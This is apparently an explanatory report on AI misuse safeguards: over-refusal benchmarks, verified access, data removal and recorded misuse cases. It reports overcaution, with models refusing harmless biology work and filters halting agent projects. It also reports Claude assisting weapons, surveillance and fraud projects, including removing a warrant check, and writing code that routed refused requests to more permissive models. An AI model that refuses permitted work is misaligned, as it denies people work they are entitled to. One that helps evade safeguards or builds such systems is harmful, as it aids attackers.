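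The October score for Claude Opus 5.5 is much worse than any in the original study. Marshall and colleagues had argued that over-refusal mostly happens near the boundary. This was plausible for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused about 34 harmless prompts, because all of them could have been among the 60 that are close to the boundary. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 90, so even if it refused all 60 boundary prompts, it must also have refused about 30 of the 84 on ordinary biology. By 5 November it refused about 62, so nearly all of its mistakes could have been near the boundary.

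A company's safety report describes a model's safeguards around the time of release. A hospital or laboratory that chose a model based on that report could find a few weeks later that the model refuses quite different questions than it did at release.

### Alarming words and hidden dangers

Filters often react to how a request sounds. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested this with two sets of tasks for AI agents. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, many of which contain words like "pathogen". They also wrote 46 tasks that look ordinary but conceal a biological hazard, which an agent can recognise only by analysing the accompanying data.

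Sixteen combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. Combinations that refused many tasks in one set also tended to refuse many in the other, which suggests that the same surface wording caused both sets of refusals.

Most of the refusals came from filters that act before the model reads the data. A filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks sent to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues then asked the agents to judge whether each task was safe instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. Analysing the biology may work better than reacting to words, but the improvement was small, and the filters had blocked so many attempts that few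 remained to measure.

These tasks are a severe test because their writers deliberately hid the hazards. The routine tasks aren't all free of risk, and Wintermute and colleagues don't expect an ideal agent to accept every one.

Counting refusals can also make a model look careful when it is merely unhelpful. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions. The three versions involve the same kind of work on proteins from a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous source. A model that recognises danger should refuse the dangerous version much more often than the harmless one.

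| Model | Refused, harmless version | Refused, dangerous version | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused the most requests overall but barely distinguished between the dangerous and harmless versions. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh of 19 models in overall refusals but had the largest difference in refusal rates between the two versions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests as Claude Opus 4.6, which had already refused every dangerous version, so the extra caution had no benefit on this test.

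But refusing the "dangerous" version isn't always correct. In one task, the user wants a protein that attaches to a bacterial toxin, which could be the start of an antidote. Marshall and colleagues would allow verified scientists much of this kind of help. A large difference in the table is a good sign in a model for the general public, but less clearly so in a model for toxin researchers.

Kimi K2.6 also behaved differently on the two benchmarks. It refused fewer than 30% of the BioTIER prompts that it should have refused, but more than 90% of even the harmless protein-design tasks. The difference could come from the wording, the subject, or the service through which the researchers accessed the model. A single benchmark is therefore a weak basis for calling a model cautious or permissive.

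Developers also differ in which questions their models refuse. Marshall and colleagues compared the models' patterns of refusal and found that overall refusal rates explained 61% of the variation. Another 10% was related to whether a prompt was practical or conceptual. Anthropic's models more often refused both kinds of question, while recent OpenAI and Google models concentrated their refusals more on practical ones. If practical help is what most beginners lack, refusing conceptual questions adds little protection against misuse by beginners, though it might matter more for experts.

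### Checking who is asking

BioTIER's middle tier requires a developer to know something about the user. Verified access means giving a person or organisation more of a model's abilities after checking who they are and why they need them.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do this on a limited scale. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced that vetted developers and US government partners could use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, for work such as preparing for pandemics. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists "trust-based access" among the newer version's safeguards.

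In June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but it passed certain sensitive requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic relaxed some of those safeguards in Claude Mythos 5, and HLTH (2026) reports that it limited this version to members of its cyber-defence programme, Project Glasswing, and selected biology researchers. Anthropic also has a verification programme for life scientists, which IntuitionLabs describes as invite-only.

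It is easier to check who someone is than what they intend to do. The government scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters would have passed most checks on his job and employer. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may share their login details or impersonate a scientist, and that institutions vary in how well they supervise research. Verification can also exclude honest people, such as students and independent researchers without a well-known institution to vouch for them.

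A developer that switches off its filters for verified users depends more on the model's training to refuse the worst requests. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found that, with the biology filters off, it refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the safety checks on DNA orders. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused every request.

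The versions with all safeguards on refused every request throughout, so testing only the public product would have missed the problem. Someone who tricked the filters, or had been given access without them, would have met almost no resistance from the early version.

### Why cybersecurity depends more on the user

In biology, developers can restrict some topics that most biologists never need. Cybersecurity has fewer topics like this because attackers and defenders use the same skills. For example, a security team may write a program that attacks its own website to check that a fix works, and a criminal could use the same program against a company that hasn't applied the fix.

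A filter that blocked every request for such a program would therefore block many defenders at work. Developers rely more on deciding who can use their strongest models for hacking. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in late June, two weeks after the US government effectively banned it. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the government had approved.

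OpenAI called its restriction temporary and said this kind of government process shouldn't become the long-term default. Limited access gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before criminals get a model that is equally good at finding them. However, the small organisations that most need help are unlikely to be on the first customer list, and a government that approves the list can favour some companies over others.

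Developers also look at what an account does over time, because a single request to check a server for a known flaw reveals little about the user's intent. A user who spends the next month testing the same company's servers and writing up repairs looks like a security contractor. One who moves between dozens of unrelated organisations and asks for help copying files looks much more like a criminal.

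Monitoring may reveal a pattern of misuse only after the first victims have lost data, and an attacker can spread the work across several accounts. Monitoring also requires developers to store and examine records of what their customers do, including the honest ones. Developers can't monitor a model once people have downloaded it and are running it on their own computers.

### Removing dangerous material from training

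Developers of open-weight models have a harder problem because they publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run it. Users can then leave out the developer's filters or retrain the model to stop refusing.

Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests still has some value, since many users will never alter the model. The first open-weight model from the company Reflection refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and helps with 81.5% of harmless ones, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). But a determined attacker would have good reason to remove those refusals.

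Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so attackers have less to unlock. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large open-weight model. The British and American governments had already jointly assessed the cyber abilities of its predecessor, Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the leading American models but helped with attacks without objection.

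*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the model's hacking ability, amid growing fears about AI-powered cyberattacks. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and compared the result with a version trained on all the data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the full version solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of exploiting real software flaws, and the released version solved 81%.

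The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but this loss was small compared with the model's overall progress. Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement Moonshot would otherwise have released. DeepSeek's competing open-weight model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test.

The likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an excellent programmer, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. A model that understands how software works can often figure out how to break it without having studied many attacks. Moonshot could not have removed more of the model's hacking skill without making it worse at the work most customers want it for.

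Removal might work better for BioTIER's top tier, where some of the dangerous knowledge consists of particular facts and procedures. The details of an unusual laboratory method, for example, are hard to derive from general biology. But a model with internet access could look up anything that is still public, and someone with the missing documents could train an open-weight model on them. Removal therefore makes misuse harder mostly for people who don't already have the information.

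### The dispute over blocked research

Many scientists think the safeguards block far too much ordinary work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a researcher's blog post from September, reports that Claude Opus refused to explain what a k-mer is. The term is basic vocabulary in genetics and means a stretch of DNA of a fixed length. In the same week, the model freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

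The researcher and a colleague then asked several models to explain a laboratory method for preparing patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 answered, and the colleague, a molecular biologist, scored its answer 75%. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85% at their highest settings. One question marked by one person isn't enough to rank the models, but the refusal is consistent with SecureBio's finding that Claude Opus 5.5 still refused most harmless prompts a month later.

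Blocked requests do more damage when an agent makes them, because one refusal can end a whole project. Suppose a harmless analysis takes 20 steps and a filter checks each step separately. With the broad filter's false-alarm rate of 5%, about 64% of such analyses would stop before the end, compared with about 2% with the narrow filter's rate of 0.1%.

Wintermute and colleagues add that their routine tasks came from published papers, so a model that refuses them is stricter than the journals that printed the work. That comparison is fair for information a reader could use directly, but a capable model can also adapt a method to the reader's own equipment or work out why it failed, which a journal can't do.

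Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company needed strong protections to release Claude Fable 5 widely and quickly, because the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others. Anthropic defends the broad restrictions by saying the alternative was to make most people wait for the model.

Anthropic has also made false alarms less disruptive by passing flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned of the arrangement in June. The user may still get an answer, but not from the model they chose. The weaker model also needs its own safeguards if it can help an attacker.

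An August update cut these transfers for biology requests by about 85%, according to IntuitionLabs. Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. It acknowledged that Claude Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised to give vetted biologists access. The complaint was therefore largely correct about professional work, though most people with everyday medical questions would no longer notice the filter.

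The speed of these improvements suggests that many of the blocked requests had never needed blocking. After a single week, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 50% more harmless prompts and refused almost as many dangerous ones as before. This weakens the argument that the stricter October filter was necessary for safety. Anthropic still might not have been able to release the model safely with the looser filter from the start, since a developer may need to see what people ask before it can tell which requests to block.

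Strict refusal by one developer does little to prevent misuse if other developers' capable models answer the same requests. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, usually answered 379 of the 398 BioTIER prompts that models should refuse.

Nobody has measured how much useful research the filters prevent or how many attacks they stop, so the dispute is partly about whether people would rather risk blocking research or allowing an attack. Wintermute and colleagues think the rules should be stricter for a chatbot anyone can use than for a platform limited to verified scientists. That would help a virologist at a university, but a student who hasn't yet joined a laboratory would still have to use the public chatbot.

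## What recorded misuse shows

Developers build their tests and filters on guesses about who will misuse an AI system and what those people will ask for. Actual attempts can confirm or correct these guesses, and a few reveal a kind of misuse that nobody had listed. By late 2026, the published cases included cyberattacks and research on dangerous viruses, which developers had expected, as well as missile guidance software and a system for monitoring a whole country's mobile phones.

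### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about a feared misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether an AI system can do the harmful task even once. Performance is how well it does the task, including how reliable and cheap it is and whether it beats existing tools. Observed use is whether anyone uses it for that task in practice. Capability evaluations and uplift trials mostly give evidence about the first two.

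Suppose a school worries that pupils will cheat in French exams with a translation app. A teacher can show that this is plausible by getting the app to translate one exam passage. If the app's translations earn better marks than pupils get with a dictionary, it also performs well. But when the school looks at what pupils do, it may find that they mostly use the app to forge notes from French-speaking parents.

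Goldstein and Sastry learn from observed use by asking what people use the system for, who those people are and how often they use it that way. The answers could change the threat model. For example, researchers who worry that terrorists will ask a model for new chemical weapons might find that terrorists use it to plan the timing of an attack, or that the people asking about chemicals work for a state with little expertise of its own.

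Security analysts have been wrong before about how a technology would be misused. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

Plausibility and performance tests also cover only the misuses that somebody has thought to test. Observed use can reveal others that people misusing the system came up with.

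### Anthropic's September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It sorts the cases into seven harm areas: cyberattacks, biological research, conventional weapons, surveillance, fraud, covert influence campaigns and illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and Anthropic calls it illicit when a company does this covertly to copy a model without permission.

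Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical of misuse. The cases show what some people have tried, but not how often people try it, so they answer only two of Goldstein and Sastry's three questions.

Apart from one case of distillation, all of the misuse involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the stronger Fable or Mythos. Better safeguards may be part of the reason, but people also had much less opportunity to misuse the stronger models, because Anthropic released Fable to the public only in June and never made Mythos generally available.

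### How a developer finds cases, and what it misses

Anthropic finds misuse through automated classifiers, its own investigations and tips from outsiders. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Some users reveal themselves in conversation with Claude, as when people working for Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location but repeatedly named their employers and job titles.

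An AI developer can see an operation much earlier than a social media company can. Anthropic may see someone write the instructions for a network of fake accounts before any of the accounts post. Once the material leaves Claude, Anthropic can no longer see the operation and has to rely on public sources to find out whether anyone read the material.

The people a developer catches misusing a model may differ from those it misses. Suppose 100 careless people and 100 careful people misuse a model, and investigators catch 50 of the careless and 5 of the careful. Careless people would then make up about 91% of the known cases, though they are only half of those misusing the model. Finding twice as many cases in the same way would leave that percentage unchanged. Goldstein and Sastry warn that more data can even make the bias worse.

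Anthropic also keeps no record of conversations on some services that promise not to store them, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models or with models they run on their own computers. The phone surveillance system, built for Mali's intelligence service, runs on local models. Anthropic banned the consultant who had used Claude to design it, but the ban didn't affect the finished system.

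The public sees even less, because it depends on what companies choose to publish. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it released the report. Anthropic therefore stood to gain from looking vigilant, and in the report's section on distillation it accuses its competitors of copying its product. These are reasons to treat its interpretations with some caution, though it published enough detail about many of the cases for others to check parts of them.

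### Five biology cases

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries in its five biology cases. Each case involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

| Subject | Who was involved | Help they wanted | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Apparently civilian researchers, for work at a military institute | A grant application for research that could make the virus more dangerous | Blocked the application, but later allowed editing of related research |
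| Avian influenza | A researcher with a credible institution | Planning studies, analysing data and writing up research on how the virus adapts to mammals | Blocked the work on stronger models, but two weak ones helped for weeks |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer of an unauthorised reseller, for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application, drafted in about an hour | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus |
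| Animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | A catalogue of venom toxins and software for improving them as medicines | Mostly allowed it |
| Bacterial toxins and viral proteins | A researcher in a national programme | Redesigning toxins and writing progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

Anthropic eventually banned accounts, but its biology classifier let through most of the work in the last three cases. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Several news headlines and summaries nevertheless described Anthropic as having blocked the misuse.

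The people Anthropic found were trained scientists who wanted help with new research. No case involved a beginner trying to rescue a failed laboratory procedure. Developers built much of their early protection around beginners who want to copy a known weapon, but these cases show that trained scientists need watching too.

Intent was hard to judge because each project had a believable peaceful purpose. Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, and venoms have led to useful medicines. The scientist who redesigned toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That looks suspicious, but a researcher might also do it to protect unpublished work.

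Even a scientist who answers honestly might not know what their research is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive science because nobody had told them the programme's real goal.

*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, as saying that the cases did not show whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. All of the pathogens already cause disease somewhere in the world, and the US military also funds infectious disease research. Koblentz would want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding, and whether the country had an active weapons programme.

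Koblentz said getting around Anthropic's restrictions on certain countries might be a sign of secrecy. But scientists might also do it because they want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, thought the cases were compatible with legitimate researchers trying to get the same help as their American and European colleagues. Anthropic's figures fit this reading fairly well. In 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

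Anthropic judged that Claude gave the bird flu researcher only limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data and some help designing studies. Opus 5 gave the orthopoxvirus applicant more help, supplying the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. A grant application can win funding and approval for a project, but someone must still carry out the experiments.

The chikungunya case also shows that one company's refusals can achieve little. The operator of the platform that carried the request regained access within days of the ban. The operator then changed its service to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

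### Six weapons cases and the tests that followed

For years, developers had tested whether models would help with biological weapons and hacking, but they had done much less testing for conventional weapons. Anthropic's report describes six cases of weapons-related misuse: three from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. It used Claude in place of software engineers to develop the guidance software, with one copy of the model writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all.

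The group then fired a guided rocket in a test that apparently failed. Within hours, its members were using Claude again to try to find out why. This is the clearest example in the report of someone seeking practical help after a failure. Anthropic has no evidence that the group went on to field a working weapon, so it is unclear how much the help achieved. By then the group had also built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude.

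The other five cases had less to do with fixing a particular failure:

- Russian freelancers developed most of the software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, without human approval. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.
- A Chinese defence researcher built a planning tool for disabling an opponent's air defences, then changed its standard scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
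- Somebody linked to a Chinese defence manufacturer drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude played a hostile reviewer so that the author could improve each draft.
- A Russian purchasing manager had Claude look for suppliers and write letters to get goods with both civilian and military uses.
- A Chinese defence writer compiled briefings on foreign microwave weapons from public sources.

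These cases led Anthropic to add classifiers for requests about weapons development and powerful explosives, and to develop new capability evaluations. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), published the same day as the threat report, describes the evaluations. Goldstein and Sastry put observed use last in their scheme, but in this case observed use prompted the performance tests.

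The recorded cases of misuse included surveillance as well as weapons, and two tests resemble work in those cases. In one, a model writes software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. It gets 12 launches and can revise its code after each, using the sort of data an engineer would collect from a test flight. In the other, the model works out where someone took a photograph.

| Model | Launches that hit a parked, easily visible vehicle | Median error in locating a photograph |
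|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 181 km |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 37 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 47 km |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 385 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 384 km |

Opus 5 did best on the drone test, although it is open to the public and Anthropic restricts Mythos. A developer that ranked its models by their danger in hacking or biology could therefore put its safeguards against weapons work on the wrong model. Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 5 at locating photographs. Its median error was also well below the 151 km of the best players of GeoGuessr, a game about recognising places, though the players saw different images.

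The drone results don't show that these models can produce a working weapon. Every flight was simulated, and almost every attempt failed when the vehicle was camouflaged or tried to escape. Anthropic didn't measure how much the models would help a person, and weapon makers still need materials and factories. But each model worked alone without internet access, so an engineer working with it could probably get further.

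### Why Anthropic looks at the whole cyberattack

Anthropic thinks AI adds more risk across a whole cyberattack than by producing exploits alone, the programs that take advantage of software flaws. It agrees that AI-produced exploits, which many people worry about most, are dangerous. But an attacker also has to research targets, build tools, navigate unfamiliar systems and sort through stolen data. Each of these jobs used to require skilled labour, and attackers can now give much of that work to AI agents.

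Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. For speed, it cites a break-in in which an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. For scale, it describes a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, who targeted 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers and got inside at least 14.

Anthropic doesn't define depth precisely, but it seems to mean how much an attacker can do with each victim. A hacking group linked to Russian state espionage used AI throughout its operations. The group stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design. An activist turned stolen records into a search engine where users could look up by name people affiliated with a political movement.

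These cases are weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial, because nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without Claude. Skilled criminals could break into some companies in hours before they had AI agents. However, these cases involved real organisations with real defences, which the trials lacked.

Anthropic says none of the operations relied on a wholly new technique. Yet one Chinese-speaking group used AI to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the activist used an undocumented flaw to enter at least four websites. Anthropic may mean that the attackers found new flaws of a familiar kind. Either way, help with a single exploit was important in some of these attacks, even if most of the work went into other tasks.

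### What 832 banned accounts had in common

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that the SaferAI researchers also used.

Of these accounts, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware, a way of preparing for attacks. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a victim's systems.

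Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They chose addition because multiplying would give zero to somebody who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score measures how much an account should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

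Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally poor predictor. The median attacker used 16, but several low-risk attackers used more than 30.

Guru and colleagues think a better sign of danger is orchestration, in which an AI agent links many steps of an attack and decides what to do next. Their main example is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum score of 100, yet its 30 techniques were comparable to what dozens of medium-risk attackers used. Unlike them, the attackers in this campaign had set up Claude to carry out much of the operation by itself.

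One extreme case can't establish how well orchestration predicts danger in general. Accounts that used AI for lateral movement scored about 10 points higher on average, but this result is less informative because the scoring method gives that activity a high weight.

People directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins that the September report describes. People also still chose the targets and decided how to profit from stolen data. Orchestration is therefore probably a better guide to how many victims an attacker can reach than to how much harm each one suffers.

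The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from about 34% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more low- and mid-skilled people using models during live attacks. This fits RAND's follow-up study, which found that an agent could do most of a novice's hacking.

### What OpenAI and Google have reported

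OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, similarly found people adding AI to their existing ways of working. An organised scam network, apparently in Cambodia, wanted to work more efficiently and make fewer errors. Some people also seemed to be using several companies' models.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeated that attackers typically combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other ordinary tools. The full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and more like a native speaker's. A single message of this kind would give a filter little evidence of misuse.

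Google also investigates break-ins at other organisations, so it can learn about an attack from the victim's side even if the attacker never used Google's Gemini models. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were becoming more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malware. In the May edition, the group described a move towards using AI on an "industrial scale".

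Google has also reported a case that fits the narrower view of the danger. It found an attacker with a working exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers, and believes the attacker used AI to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google says that discovering the exploit may have prevented this.

All three companies describe AI speeding up familiar crimes, which makes the finding more credible than if only Anthropic had reported it. But all three have trouble detecting careful attackers and misuse of privately run models, so their agreement doesn't rule out a kind of misuse that they all miss.

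### Two bombings

Police and court records can include chatbot use that the company never noticed, because investigators start from a crime and then search the suspect's devices.

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion and had asked it about explosives. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him information already available online and had warned against illegal activity.

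In May 2025, a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who set it off and injured four other people. According to a federal criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice, the bomber used an AI chat program to look for information about explosives. Prosecutors accused the accomplice of supplying chemicals, which a chatbot could not have done.

These records show that the bombers used chatbots, but not that they needed them. Breivik built a much deadlier bomb in 2011 with information from the ordinary internet. The bombers asked practical questions, as expected from the claim about narrow and operational help, but neither attack came close to causing severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

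### Narrow help and ordinary work

The recorded cases only partly support the claim that the most serious failures are narrow, concrete and operational. Some people wanted help with a particular problem, but many of the most worrying projects consisted of long stretches of ordinary engineering or office work.

| Case | What AI contributed | Type of help |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket test in Yemen | Help looking for the cause of a failure | Narrow, within a broad engineering project |
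| Unknown flaw reported by Google | A working exploit | Narrow |
| Las Vegas bombing | Answers about explosives | Narrow, but publicly available |
| Orthopoxvirus research | A complete grant application | Broad scientific planning |
| Russian drone swarm | Most of the software | Broad engineering |
| Russian purchasing | Supplier searches and letters | Broad office work |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | Software design and programming | Broad engineering |
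| Dating-app fraud | About 2.4 million messages in two weeks | Ordinary conversation at large scale |

The Mali case fits the claim least well. A consultant, apparently working alone, used Claude to build a system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks. The system could produce a file on any phone number, and the consultant removed a check that required a warrant. Human rights groups and the US government have documented that Mali's security services abduct and detain opponents and journalists.

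Most of this work was ordinary programming that would look harmless out of context. The same problem appeared in Iran, where Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with many of the tools that security agencies used for profiling. In the dating-app case, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people who talked with at least 25,000 users. The operator's instructions looked like those for a normal role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

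These cases still fit part of the claim. The help was operational, since it produced working software and messages that people could use immediately. It also eased a bottleneck, because the consultant would otherwise have needed a team of programmers. But the whole project was short of labour, so refusing to help with any single step would not have stopped it.

Detection bias makes it hard to say which type of misuse is more common or more dangerous. A broad project produces thousands of messages, any of which may reveal its purpose. Someone who needs only one fix may ask a single question that looks like normal troubleshooting. Developers are therefore more likely to miss this narrow kind of help, which is the kind the claim is about, and broad projects are probably overrepresented among known cases.

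### Changing the list of domains

Observed use is strong evidence for keeping cyberattacks on developers' lists. In biology, it suggests that developers should pay more attention to trained scientists with institutional backing, while keeping their protections against novices. Those protections may be one reason that none of Anthropic's five cases involved a novice.

The evidence on manipulation is mixed. Anthropic described nine influence operations, and most of the material it found attracted little or no real attention. This partly supports OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion as a source of severe harm. But Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The operations that reached the most people used established state radio and television, and they needed much less from AI because they already had an audience.

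Conventional weapons and surveillance are the clearest candidates to add. A missile or drone programme could plausibly kill thousands of people, which would meet OpenAI's standard for severity. But governments already have such weapons, so the risk is "net new" only if AI lets a smaller group build them or lets an existing programme do something it couldn't do before. The Yemeni rocket failed, and as far as Anthropic knew, the drone swarm had not flown in combat.

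Surveillance fits OpenAI's definition less well, because a system that helps a government detain its critics may do enormous harm without causing thousands of deaths. A law that protects fundamental rights, such as the EU's AI Act, can cover it more easily. Developers can also act without first deciding how severe a misuse is. Anthropic, for example, built its weapons classifiers and tests in response to the recorded cases, without first adding a formal threshold for weapons to its safety policy.

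A lack of recorded cases is a poor reason to drop a domain. Anthropic reported no attempts to develop nuclear weapons, but its seven harm areas covered only the misuse it had found and chosen to describe. Goldstein and Sastry write that people who ignored one generation of models may use the next. Published records can lag well behind what companies know. Anthropic found the chikungunya and bird flu cases in May 2026, four months before it told the public. As far as it knew, no private company had published evidence of this kind before.
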